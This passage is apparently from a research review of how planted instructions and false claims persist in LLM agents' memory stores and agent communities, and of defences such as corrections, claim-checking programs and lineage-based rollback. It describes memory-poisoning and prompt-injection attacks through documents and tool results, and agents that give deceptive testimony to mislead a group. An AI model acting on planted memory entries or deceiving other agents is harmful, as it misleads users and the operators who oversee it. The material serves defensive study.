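The product is more than 50 times higher in HERMES than in OpenClaw, although both use the same model. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how the programs handle memory. HERMES has a looser rule about what to save, and it loads its saved memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session. OpenClaw saves less and consults its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. OpenClaw's second rate is less certain than the others because so few false entries reached its memory.

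In HERMES, false information that the agent had saved affected its later response about half as often as a saved explicit command, which did so 86.3% of the time.

### False memories about the user

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the writing, retrieval and use of false memories separately. They hid instructions in documents to make an assistant save something false about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand, and counted an entry as written if it kept the intended meaning. To test retrieval, they placed false memories among harmless ones in a new session and recorded whether the assistant's memory system selected them. To test use, they put the false memory in the model's context and checked whether it influenced the conversation.

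The table covers cases where false memories meant to change the assistant's conversation were followed by questions on a related subject. The assistant controlled what was saved to its memory, and a separate model chose which memories to retrieve. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Written | Retrieved | Used | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 94 | 42 | 39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 92 | 54 | 50 |
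| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 91 | 69 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 90 | 83 | 66 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 91 | 78 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 95 | 85 | 78 |

Multiplying the rate of saving entries by the rate of acting on them gives almost the same result for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 saves nearly everything but is the least likely to act on it, while Sonnet refuses many entries but relies more on those it has. A test of only saving or only use would therefore rank these two models wrongly.

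The products are approximate because the researchers measured the steps on different samples. Their own end-to-end rates for this setting range from 41.0% to 73.9%. An appendix gives a lower written rate for DeepSeek, 82.2%, which would reduce its product to 66%.

The rates at which the claim was saved reflect a determined attacker, because Pulipaka and colleagues had searched for a form of the document that assistants would readily save. With a simpler form from earlier research, the rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 79.0% for DeepSeek. Saving rates were also generally lower when a separate program, rather than the assistant, decided what to save.

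The subject of the later question strongly affected whether the false memory was retrieved and used. When the question was unrelated to the memory, the separate model selected the memory only 3% to 8% of the time. Even when the memory was in context, it influenced at most 6% of the unrelated conversations.

An embedding search was less selective. Pulipaka and colleagues tested one on stores of 40 to 60 memories, retrieving the top 5 or the top 15. For unrelated questions, the false memory was in the top 15 in 34% to 44% of cases and in the top 5 in 3% to 6%. Picking 15 of 50 memories at random would include it 30% of the time, so much of the top-15 rate comes from the number of memories retrieved rather than from any resemblance to the question.

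By contrast, the embedding search returned false memories about how to carry out tasks at least 98% of the time with either value of *k*, even for tasks unrelated to the attacker's goal. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to the memories' resemblance to the requests that agents receive. Once these memories were in context, models acted on them 60% to 89% of the time on related tasks. This range measures use after retrieval, although the paper's introduction presents it as a retrieval rate.

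### Five memory systems over many tasks

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a planted instruction through a series of ordinary tasks. In each of 93 main series, an agent completed 3 to 35 tasks in one field, such as banking or travel, and saved a record after each. The researchers added an instruction, such as to send a certain email, to one tool result in the first task and then let the agent continue. They compared five memory systems, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model.

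The table gives the results for the basic version of the instruction, in percent. "Written" includes fragments and paraphrases. The next three columns cover the tasks after the first.

| Memory system | Written | Tasks with instruction retrieved | Used, if retrieved | Tasks affected | Series affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 45.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 | 24.7 |
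| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 38.7 |

The retrieval rate here covers all series, including those in which the system failed to save the instruction. The share of tasks affected is therefore the retrieval rate times the use rate, without multiplying by the written rate as well. For A-MEM, this share is 0.898 × 0.234, or 21.0%.

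Four of the systems saved the instruction almost every time, but they differed greatly in how often they returned it. A-MEM searches whole session notes, which keep much of the original text. Graphiti also stores the session, but its searches return short facts extracted from it. In one banking series, Graphiti stored an exact copy of the instruction, but the facts it returned never included it. Memora can return the original session along with a fact, so retrieving even a harmless fact can bring the planted text back into context.

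Use was lower, at 14% to 24%, than in the study of false user memories. The tasks probably explain much of the gap. An instruction to send an unrelated email has little to do with most office work, whereas a false preference can fit easily into a conversation about the same subject. A factual claim that answers the user's question should be even easier to use. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, readers told to rely only on the store repeated an uncontested false claim almost every time.

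The last two columns show that the effects clustered in certain series. If each later task in A-MEM had an independent 21% chance of being affected, 85% of series with eight later tasks, about the average, would be affected at least once. Only 45.7% of series were, so the instruction affected some series repeatedly and many not at all. The clustering is clearest in Letta, where the shares of tasks and series affected were nearly the same. Letta supplies a core block of memory with every task, so the agent receives any instruction stored there each time.

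Retrieval was less likely when the memory held more genuine material. In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues added about 48 harmless conversations to the memory before the first task. They also used a stronger version of the instruction and mixed tasks from different fields. The earlier conversations cut Letta's retrieval rate from 55.7% to 7.9%, and none of its later tasks were affected. In A-MEM and Memora, the rate fell by more than 30 percentage points. Memora carried out the instruction in only 5.3% of later tasks, but 45.2% of the task series were affected at least once. A low rate per task can therefore add up when an agent works for a long time.

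Using an entry can also create new copies of it. The benchmark doesn't save retrieved text again, but it does save what the agent writes and does in response. If the agent follows the instruction, the record of that task may repeat it. Some systems also rewrite older notes to include new material. In the main experiment, the search returned at least one later copy in about 40% of the A-MEM tasks where the instruction was retrieved. In 8% of them, it returned only later copies.

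## Why a claim outlasts the agent that planted it

If the operators in the Tarnwick example switch off agent A, which invented the filter, the claim can survive in four ways. A's review stays in the library, where searches still find it. B's private note still mentions several confirmations. C and D may keep telling each other about the filter. Agents that accept the claim may also keep publishing their own reviews (write-back).

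Each explanation implies a different remedy. Deleting A's review ends the claim if agents rely on that text alone, but does little if they also remember it. If conversation sustains the claim, the claim should last only in groups above the growth threshold of the basic spread model. If write-back is essential, the claim should fade once honest agents stop publishing. An experiment can tell these explanations apart only by removing one carrier and keeping the others, but most experiments remove only the planting agent.

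### Withdrawal in the simulated web

Yu and colleagues let the planting agent act in rounds 0 to 4 and silenced it from round 5. Its articles stayed searchable, and the five honest agents kept their private notes and continued searching, talking and publishing until round 10. The test used two small models in a fully connected network. The table gives acceptance rates in percent.

| Model and plausibility | Round 5 | Round 10, agent withdrawn | Round 10, agent still active |
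|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, highly plausible | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, moderately plausible | 95.0 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, implausible | 74.1 | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, impossible | 71.4 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, highly plausible | 73.3 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, moderately plausible | 73.8 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, implausible | 50.5 | 49.8 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, impossible | 56.9 | 56.9 | 57.9 |

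Round 5 is the baseline because honest agents in that round still respond to what the planting agent wrote in round 4. After the planting agent's withdrawal, acceptance of the claim stayed within 0.8 percentage points of its round 5 level. Keeping the agent active raised final acceptance by at most 2.6 points.

Acceptance had levelled off by then. Even when the planting agent stayed active to the end, the final figures were within two points of those for round 5. Withdrawing the agent earlier, say after round 1, would be a harder test because more agents would still be undecided.

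The withdrawal also hardly changed what a search could find. By round 5 the planting agent had published five articles, and each search returns only three results. If all five honest agents had accepted the claim from round 1 onward, they would have added 20 articles by the end of round 4.

Stored texts alone are probably enough to sustain a claim among Qwen3-8B agents. In the channel comparison, agents with web search but no notes or messages started afresh in every round, yet they accepted claims about as often as agents with all three channels. The planting agent was still publishing during that test, but one false document among the search results is usually enough to make this model accept the claim.

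The withdrawal test can't show whether the claim would have persisted through memory or conversation without the articles. It also leaves out the more cautious models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

### Private memory without the texts

The low acceptance among agents with only private memory is weak evidence about persistence, because those agents had never read anything in favour of the claim. A proper test would first let agents take in the claim, then delete the messages and articles and question the agents again.

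The long-term setting of MANBENCH comes closest to testing whether a claim outlasts the agents that planted it, because the agent answers from its own summary after the scripted conversation is gone. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, for example, answered 32.1% of questions wrongly when alone, 62.5% with the conversation in view and 53.4% with only its summary. About 70% of the error added by the conversation therefore remained when the model had only its summary.

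With the generic group, summaries by nine of the 13 models kept between two thirds and nine tenths of the added errors. Claude 4 Sonnet kept 44% and Llama 3.3 70B kept 20%. GPT-5's summary kept none, and Llama 3.1 8B's added more errors.

A false answer can therefore survive in an agent's private memory after the original texts are deleted, at least once and in most models. But the agent wrote its summary immediately after the conversation and answered alone. Agents in a community rewrite their notes every round and hear from others, which might weaken a claim or strengthen it. No published experiment appears to have tested this by deleting the texts while a group of agents kept their notes and continued talking.

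### Honest agents repeating the claim

Conversation can sustain a claim only if the agents that believe it say so. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared what agents said in a group with what they answered in private. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them argued for a fixed false answer. The agents had no searchable store or private notes, and each saw only the current round and the previous five. After every round, the researchers asked each honest agent the question in a separate call that the others could not see.

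On average across six models, 0.6% of honest agents ended with the false answer when no agent planted it, compared with 44.8% when one agent planted it and 60.5% when three did. With three agents planting it, honest agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%.

Agents whose private answer was false endorsed the claim in their public messages 34.3% of the time. Otherwise they mostly ignored the claim (36.6%) or hedged (21.2%). In one discussion about the birthplace of the painter Jan van de Cappelle, an agent privately gave the false answer, Orchies, both before and after a round. In the chat, it only asked why so many others had found the true answer, Amsterdam.

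An agent that keeps quiet about a claim does little to spread it, so conversation may sustain claims less well than the agents' private answers suggest. But opposition was also weak, since agents that privately gave the true answer publicly rejected the false one in only 61.9% of their turns. Huang and colleagues also found that honest agents pass the false answer on to each other once they have adopted it.

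The planting agents stayed active throughout the main experiment, so its results don't show whether a claim outlasts them. The same design could test this, though. Once the planting agents had been silent for more than five rounds, the honest agents would no longer see their messages, and only the honest agents' own messages could keep the claim going.

### A false witness who leaves the discussion

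*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that plants false claims while holding part of the evidence its group needs. The test framework, ForesightSafety-TIDE, consists of 120 stories in which characters move an object. Five agents play the characters, and each sees only some of the moves. Together they have to work out where the object ends up.

In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the green pantry. Only Hannah and Lucas see the last move, and neither knows it is the last. Together, the four agents other than Hannah have enough evidence to find the answer, but none of them can find it alone.

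The researchers ran each story in an honest version and a deceptive one. In the deceptive version, one of the two witnesses to the last move, here Hannah, gives false testimony to suggest that the object is in its second-to-last location. In a third of the stories this agent invents another move, in another third it exaggerates how long it watched, and in the rest it presents an old report as recent.

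Every agent answers privately five times: before any communication, after reading a board with everyone's testimony, and after each of three rounds of discussion. It may answer "unknown". In both versions, the final count excludes the agent in Hannah's role, and a majority requires at least three of the other four to agree. The table combines 360 runs of each version, with groups running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5.

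| Final outcome | All honest (%) | One deceiver (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.50 | 14.17 |
| Majority for the planted location | 4.44 | 43.33 |
| Majority for another location | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| No majority for any location | 22.50 | 42.22 |

The gap in true majorities between the honest and deceptive versions had reached about 85% of its final size by the time the agents had read the testimony board, before any discussion. Discussion then pushed each group further in the direction it was already going, raising true majorities by 10.83 points in the honest version and planted majorities by 15.83 points in the deceptive one.

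But the drop from 72.50% to 14.17% overstates the agents' failure. The agents knew that at most one of them might be unreliable, and Yan and colleagues designed every deceptive story so that the evidence fit two accounts, one in which Hannah is unreliable and one in which Lucas is. "Unknown" was therefore often a reasonable answer. The groups made a clearer mistake in settling on the planted location three times as often as the true one, although the evidence did not favour it. In each story, one or two honest agents had last seen the object at the planted location, before its final move, and their outdated reports may have seemed to confirm the false claim.

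### Tracing the two testimonies

The agents had to cite the testimony or earlier statements that each public statement relied on. Yan and colleagues used these citations to trace both the false testimony and the other witness's true testimony (Lucas's, in the turnip story). A statement that cites the original testimony has order 1, a statement that cites an order-1 statement has order 2, and so on. With three rounds of discussion, the highest possible order is 3.

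The researchers tracked both testimonies through the other three agents' statements. These agents cited the two about equally often, but their agreement with the false testimony reached 70.7%, compared with 25.4% for the true one.

Agents that started from the true testimony also tended to add the false one to their reasoning. Of those that relied only on the true testimony in the first round, 82.9% had included the false testimony by the second. The reverse happened with only 38.3% of the agents that began with the false testimony.

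By the third round, statements that relied only on the false testimony had an average order of 2.66, compared with 1.33 for those that relied only on the true testimony. Agents mainly cited each other to support the false account and the witness to support the true one. Several agents therefore appeared to support the false account, although every chain of citations led back to one source.

### What changes when the witness leaves

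The deceiver spoke in every round, which could have lengthened those chains. Yan and colleagues therefore ran the 120 stories again with GPT-5.5 and had the agent in Hannah's role give true testimony, false testimony or none, then leave before the discussion began.

When the deceiver gave no testimony, the other four agents still reached a true majority in 93 runs, or 77.5%. When it gave false testimony and left, the rate was 46.67 points lower, at about 31%, which was close to the result when it stayed. Missing evidence therefore cannot be the main cause of the drop, since the group did well without any testimony from the deceiver. The similar results whether it left or stayed suggest that its later arguments added little.

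When the agent that planted the false testimony stayed in the discussion, the other agents referred to that testimony more often in later rounds, and statements that relied only on the true testimony almost disappeared. Such statements remained common when the agent left. In both cases, agents that cited the false testimony accepted it about 70% to 72% of the time. In the last round after the agent left, 273 honest agents across all the runs still cited the false testimony, and 197 of them accepted it.

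Yan and colleagues conclude that false information persists through the honest agents. These agents do repeat it, but the testimony board also stays in every agent's input until the end. The false testimony therefore remains after the agent that planted it leaves, as in the withdrawal test by Yu and colleagues. An agent in the third round can reread it even if nobody mentions it again. Hiding the board after the first reading would show how much the false information persists through repetition alone.

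### Observers with no evidence of their own

In another test, Yan and colleagues added three observers who had seen none of the moves and had them read finished discussions from the deceptive version. The observers reached a majority for the planted location in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants. But they reached a majority for the true location about as often as the participants did, in 32 runs compared with 31.

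When the observers joined the discussion, the whole group reached a majority for the planted location 90% less often, and it also reached a majority for the true location less often. The observers cited both testimonies about as often as the participants did but rarely accepted either.

Yan and colleagues describe the observers as cautious but not corrective. Caution was arguably the right response, because two accounts fit the evidence and an outsider had no way to find out which witness was lying. Such observers can stop a group from settling on a false claim, but they need further evidence to replace it with the truth.

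### The self-feeding loop

A popular explanation for why false claims persist is a feedback loop in which an agent accepts a claim and publishes an article, other agents find the article and accept the claim, and they publish more articles. Yu and colleagues suggest that such a loop can sustain false beliefs after the planting agent has gone. Two experiments broke the loop at different points, and neither showed much effect on how far false claims spread.

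In the first experiment, honest agents on Qwen3-8B were barred from publishing in the simulated web, which lowered acceptance only from 84.4% to 83.1%, but the planting agent kept publishing during the ban. Yu and colleagues did not combine the ban with a withdrawal, which would have directly tested whether write-back sustains a claim. A large effect seems unlikely for Qwen3-8B, because the five articles left by the planting agent would more than fill the results of each search.

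The second experiment used the Correlated Promotion Benchmark. Li and colleagues admitted every proposal and stopped the agents from reading the store, so that no agent could repeat what it found there. At the end, a separate reader still answered from the store. They ran 60 configurations with each of two models.

| Measure | Claude Opus 5, reading on | Claude Opus 5, reading off | Qwen3.5-9B, reading on | Qwen3.5-9B, reading off |
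|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements proposed per configuration | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| False statements proposed per configuration | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Proposals that cited a stored statement, in total | 189 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False statements stored, in total | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| Final reader gave the false answer | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

When Claude's agents had no access to the store, they proposed about a quarter as many statements, but the store ended up with only one fewer false statement. With Qwen, the number of false statements in the store didn't change. The reader gave false answers in only two or three fewer configurations out of 60.

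The false claims in this benchmark come from the documents that agents receive, and nearly always enter the store in the first two rounds. They stay because none of the policies that Li and colleagues compared ever retracts a statement, although the system allowed statements to be contested, demoted or replaced. All 1,695 false statements admitted in the study remained in the store, and no loop was needed to keep them there.

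### What repetition adds

The loop mainly adds apparent agreement. In the benchmark, extra agreement could make little difference, because the store admitted every proposal and the reader would usually repeat even a single false statement if nothing contradicted it.

Agreement should matter more when an agent or an admission rule counts supporters, as the GPT-5.5 agent did in the wristband trial. A rule that requires two sources might reject a claim at first but admit it after another agent rewords it. Li and colleagues say they have not tested whether the loop gets more false claims past policies that count support.

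Both experiments also used models that gave the loop few chances to operate. Qwen3-8B rarely needs a second article. In the benchmark, agents on Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.5-9B proposed about one false statement for every two configurations. Agents on Llama-3.1-8B proposed more than seven per configuration, mostly by restating claims without citing a source, but Li and colleagues did not switch off store reading for that model.

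With write-back, honest agents can also end up writing most of the evidence for a planted claim. Suppose a planting agent publishes one article per round in rounds 0 to 4, and five honest agents accept its claim in round 1 and each publish one article per round in rounds 1 to 10. The store then holds five articles by the planting agent and 50 by honest agents. The extra articles may not raise acceptance while all 55 are available, but they would keep the claim searchable if someone deleted the original five.

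### What each experiment left in place

The explanations are hard to separate because most experiments leave several carriers in place at once.

| Experiment | Planting agent | Its texts | Private memory | Talk among honest agents | New texts by honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, withdrawal | Gone | Kept | Kept | Yes | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues, publishing ban | Active | Kept | Kept | Yes | No |
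| Yu and colleagues, search only | Active | Kept | None | No | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, own summary | Gone | Removed | Kept | No | No |
| Yan and colleagues, false testimony, then exit | Gone | Kept | Previous answer | Yes | Yes |

The strongest evidence is that claims persist through stored texts, because agents with no memory of a claim accept it again when they find it there. The evidence that claims persist through private memory is weaker and comes from tests on single agents. No row in the table reports a test that isolates the effect of conversation or write-back after the planting agent has gone.

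Two more experiments would fill most of this gap. Both would remove the planting agent. The first would also delete every text that supports the claim, but let the honest agents keep their notes and continue talking. The second would instead stop honest agents from publishing. Both experiments would be most informative with cautious models.

### Ideas kept in files

*Mind Viruses*, a study of self-copying ideas by Papadopoulos and colleagues, shows how much an idea's persistence can depend on where an agent stores it. In one experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their entire context, so an idea could reach the next meeting only if an agent had saved it to a file. The rates at which self-copying ideas spread don't apply to plain factual claims, but a factual claim would also have to be stored outside the context to survive such a loss.

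The program loaded one file into the agents' instructions at the start of every session, but the agents had to open their other files themselves. When the idea was in the loaded file, agents passed it on in 55% of meetings. When it was only in another file, they passed it on in 17%, and in most of the failures they made no real attempt to do so. Agents with a task also tended to focus on it and forget the idea. A false claim can likewise stay in a file indefinitely without affecting anyone, until something brings it back into an agent's context.

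Papadopoulos and colleagues found that some messages kept spreading at a steady rate while their original content faded. One began as an argument for American dominance and ended as a remark about the computer systems the agents ran on. Ideas that agents copied word for word changed much less. Researchers who measure only whether a text is still circulating can therefore be wrong about whether agents still hold the original claim.

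When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions, the ideas almost completely stopped spreading. Some of the warned agents persuaded others to remove the idea from their files. The warning probably worked because these messages are easy to recognise. Unlike plain factual claims, they ask the reader to save them and pass them on.

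## Correcting and removing a claim that has spread

Switching off the agent that planted a claim leaves the claim in articles, private notes and other agents' messages. Operators can make agents more careful in advance, contradict the claim once they discover it, or delete the texts that contain it. Researchers have tested warnings and corrections in agent communities, but they have tested deletion mainly in memory systems, where no group of agents keeps repeating the claim.

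### Four measures in the simulated web

Yu and colleagues compared two preventive and two corrective measures on all 540 claims, using Qwen3-8B agents in a fully connected network. The agent that planted the claim stopped acting after round 4 in every case. The table gives the percentages for round 10.

| Measure | In force from | Acceptance | Claims that all five accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4 | 81.5 |
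| Reminder to think independently | Start | 79.7 | 76.3 |
| Official-source labels | Start | 83.4 | 80.0 |
| Refuting article on the web | Round 6 | 57.1 | 53.0 |
| Correction sent to every agent | Round 6 | 27.8 | 10.9 |

The reminder was one sentence in each honest agent's prompt, an instruction to judge for itself and assess outside information before relying on it. An agent that followed this instruction would still find several articles supporting the claim and none against it. A warning worked far better against the more recognisable self-copying ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied.

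The labels marked the genuine background pages as official. Those pages never mention the invented thing, so trusting them more gives an agent no reason to doubt the claim.

These results don't show that acting late is better, because the preventive measures were general while both corrections named the claim. Sending the same correction before round 1 would show how much timing matters, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

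Xie and colleagues measured how many rounds of work an error had affected by the time it was corrected, in a team of agents with roles such as architect and tester. The average was 1.0 rounds when the correction came at the second message step, 2.9 at the fourth, and 3.9 at the sixth. This measure naturally rises with delay, and it doesn't show whether late corrections fail more often.

### Why the notice worked better than the article

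A refuting article competes with the false ones for a place in the search results. By the end of round 5, the web holds five articles by the planting agent and up to 25 by honest agents. The researchers then add one refutation. It can rank well because it repeats the claim to dispute it, but each search returns only three results, and the other two may still support the claim. Agents that continue to accept the claim also publish more articles in each later round.

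Agents may not recognize a refutation even if it ranks well, because the excerpt they see could be the passage that restates the claim.

The notice avoids this competition because the program puts it directly among each honest agent's incoming messages, whatever the agent searches for.

The last column of the table fits this explanation. With the refuting article, nearly all the remaining acceptance came from groups in which all five agents accepted the claim. The agents share search results, so the article tends to reach all of them or none. With the notice, most of the remaining acceptance came from groups in which only some agents accepted the claim, possibly because agents normally see only the previous round's messages. A notice shown once would later remain only in the agents' private notes, which differ, while searches would keep returning the false articles.

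The two corrections also differed in wording. The notice stated that a review had found the claim false. The refuting articles were written by a separate model, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, which was instructed to argue only that a post making the claim had failed to establish it. Some of the gap between 57.1% and 27.8% may therefore come from the notice's firmer verdict. Using the same text in both channels would separate the effect of the wording from that of the channel.

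Both corrections require someone to know that the claim is false. The researchers knew because they had invented it. The operators of the hiking library would have to discover that the Tarnwick 40 doesn't exist, and they couldn't learn that from the library itself.

### Checking messages before delivery

In 2024, Ju and colleagues proposed "guardian" agents that would monitor conversations and check claims against trusted databases, along with prompts telling agents to assess new information critically. They tested both ideas in a later version of the paper and reported that critical prompts and supervising agents reduced the spread. The claims they planted contradict recorded facts, so a supervisor with a good reference source could detect them. But if it looked up a claim about an invented product, it would find nothing to confirm or refute it.

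Xie and colleagues built a more elaborate check, a program that intercepts each message between agents:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with those the program has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the confirmed ones pass. Claims that contradict them go back to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. All others count as uncertain.
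3. In the fast mode, the program forwards uncertain claims with a warning tag. In the balanced mode, it first checks those from influential agents, such as a team's manager. In the strict mode, it checks them all against a knowledge base.
4. The program records each claim's source, its status and its links to other claims. Agents can still read a claim that remains uncertain, but the program doesn't use it to confirm others.

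The researchers tested this program with three agent frameworks and three attacks. One attack stated the false claim plainly, one disguised it as company policy, and one disguised it as an urgent security warning. They compared the program with three alternatives: agents checking their own messages, a filter that evaluates whole messages (AGrail), and a guard that checks which agent may pass work to which. In the table, a result is clean if the final product does not contain the false claim. The second column averages the detailed results for the two disguised attacks.

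| Defence | Clean, all attacks (%) | Clean, disguised attacks (%) | Clean and usable, all attacks (%) | Tokens per clean, usable result | Seconds per clean, usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 32 | 6 | 32 | 12,749 | 92 |
| Fast mode | 89 | 86 | 88 | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced mode | 93 | 90 | 91 | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict mode | 94 | 93 | 93 | 57,610 | 218 |
| Whole-message filter | 79 | 69 | 11 | 19,902 | 99 |
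| Routing guard | 76 | 68 | 16 | 13,323 | 65 |

The self-check's overall score is misleading, because the plain attacks mostly fail even without a defence. It did almost nothing against the disguised attacks. The filter and the guard often kept false claims out of the final product by preventing the team from finishing its work. Xie and colleagues' program removes individual claims and lets the rest of the message through, so most tasks still produce a usable result.

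Strict mode used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the self-check and took more than twice as long. Performance also varied between frameworks. In LangGraph, strict mode kept 76.7% of results clean when the claim was presented as a security warning, and fast mode kept only 58.3% clean when the claim was presented as company policy.

Detecting a false claim helped very little unless the program also blocked it. When the researchers switched off blocking in strict mode, only 3.1% of results were clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

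The program can check only claims that its records and knowledge base cover, and the researchers built that knowledge base themselves. A claim about the Tarnwick 40 would probably stay uncertain, and the program would pass it on with a warning tag. A memory program might then drop the tag, as Mem0 dropped expressions of doubt in Kwon's tests.

### Removing a claim by lineage

Once operators know that a stored entry is false, they can use the store's lineage record, if it has one, to delete the entry and everything that depends on it. Suppose the hiking library contains four beliefs and the laboratory report in the table is a genuine test of a different filter.

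| Belief | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. The Tarnwick 40 removes lead from stream water. | Agent A's word |
| 2. A Tarnwick 40 gives enough protection near old mines. | Belief 1 |
| 3. Groups on the mine trail should pack a Tarnwick 40. | Belief 2 |
| 4. Some pocket filters remove lead. | Belief 1 or the laboratory report |

The removal then works as follows:

1. Mark belief 1 as false.
2. Follow the links from it to beliefs 2 and 4, and from belief 2 to belief 3. Hide all four beliefs from searches.
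3. Delete belief 1. Belief 2 has no other support, so delete it too.
4. Delete belief 3, which relied only on belief 2.
5. Re-examine belief 4. The laboratory report is enough to support it, so restore it with the report as its only source.

Deleting only belief 1 would have left two pieces of bad advice in the library, but deleting everything linked to it would have removed a true statement.

Counting the remaining links isn't enough to decide which beliefs to keep. "The Tarnwick 40 is the cheapest filter that removes lead" might rest on belief 1 and a price list together. After belief 1 is deleted, the price list alone can't support the sentence. The record therefore has to show whether a belief needs all of its sources or only one of them. Beliefs 2 and 3 might also cite each other, in which case each would still have a link after belief 1 was gone. A belief should return only if its remaining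 support leads back to a source outside the affected group.

### Memory systems with rollback

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, turned this kind of removal into a working program. If *F* is the set of entries known to be invalid, the affected set is

*C*(*F*) = *F* and every entry that can be reached from *F* along derivation links

The program hides all of *C*(*F*), tries to rebuild the derived entries from the sources that remain, and restores those that pass its checks. It restores an entry that depends on another rebuilt entry only if that one is restored too. Hiding the entries first prevents agents from using them during the repair. Repairs without this step took about half as long, but every affected entry stayed available until the repair was finished.

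Zhao and colleagues tested MEMOREPAIR on records of tool use (ToolBench) and long agent tasks (MemoryArena). The tests involved deleted, corrected or outdated sources, not planted claims. Six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected entries available after such a change. MEMOREPAIR left none, which is expected by design when lineage records are complete, because the program hides every entry it can reach.

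The program rebuilt much more of the memory derived from a false entry when operators supplied a corrected source than when they deleted the entry. After a deletion, it restored 22.4% of the candidates for repair in ToolBench and 5.1% in MemoryArena. With a corrected source, it restored 45.1% and 33.1%.

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines rollback with checks on what agents may store and act on. When a record is withdrawn, the system revokes every belief derived from it, and holds back derived summaries and user profiles until it can rebuild them from the remaining sources. If an agent has acted on the withdrawn record, the system logs the action as one to reverse, or as permanent if it can't be reversed. In the library example, MemTX would revoke belief 4 despite the laboratory report, because that belief derives from a withdrawn one, and someone would then have to enter the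 true statement again.

The researchers tested MemTX with five language models on 90 tasks, 60 with a trap and 30 without. They also ran 24 simulated refund cases. MemTX made 100% of the required withdrawals (its rollback recall) with four models and 96% with Qwen2.5-14B. In the refund cases, no irreversible action relied on a wrong value. With GPT-5.5, a rival system with rollback did slightly better on the 90 tasks (77.8% success, compared with 75.6% for MemTX) but had a harm rate of 25% in the refund cases. The tasks favour MemTX to some extent, because the researchers designed them around the failures it is meant to prevent.

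*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) applies the same standard to a user's stored conversations. A deletion is correct only if it removes the message and every message the model derived from it. The paper's system, DeLLM, keeps a graph of these dependencies outside the model and uses it to find what else to delete.

### Missing links and copies elsewhere

All these systems depend on complete records. If belief 2 had been reworded from belief 1 without a citation, the search for derived entries would miss beliefs 2 and 3. When Zhao and colleagues randomly removed 1% of the links from their records, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed available after the repair. When they removed 5%, 61.8% did.

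Small gaps have large effects because one missing link hides everything further along the chain. If reaching an entry requires *n* links in a row, and each is missing with probability *p*, the program misses the entry with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *n* = 19, this gives 17.4% for *p* = 1% and 62.3% for *p* = 5%, close to the measured values. The real graphs branch and vary in length, so 19 is only a rough equivalent.

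Agents often cause the gaps themselves. In one group of harder tests for MemTX, an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. MemTX and the eight systems compared with it failed every case with every model. With GPT-5.5, the researchers traced the failure to the agent not declaring the content's source.

Some of the same researchers ran into this problem in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark. The store's log did not show which stored claim an agent was restating, so Li and colleagues had to rely on the agents' declarations, which were incomplete. Operators could instead flag everything an agent wrote after reading the planted entry. That would catch uncited paraphrases, but in a store that all agents read every round, it would soon flag almost everything.

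Private notes cause a similar problem. Agent B's note about "several confirmations" may have no link to the review that prompted it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that when a system condenses its memories into summaries, it may destroy the record of where they came from, which is needed for any later deletion. B could then republish the claim from its note, and the store would treat it as new.

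Copies of a false claim can also survive in conversation logs, search indexes, saved prompts and other teams' stores. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that deleting only the visible entry can leave these copies retrievable. The survey describes a test, After-DeleteBench, that checks whether an agent reconstructs deleted information, saves it again or recalls it in a later session. The test also includes agents that never saw the information, which helps to separate real traces of it from lucky guesses.

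If developers have trained a model on the affected records, the information may also remain in its weights. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a small add-on trained on ToolBench data, scoring how well the model suppressed the withdrawn material. Repairing the memory store alone raised the score from 8.7% to 12.5%. Adding a method that changes the weights raised it to 86.4%.

A notice and a deletion could make up for each other's weaknesses. Deletion stops searches from returning the articles, and a notice reaches agents whose private notes the operators cannot edit. Yu and colleagues did not test deletion or any combination of measures.

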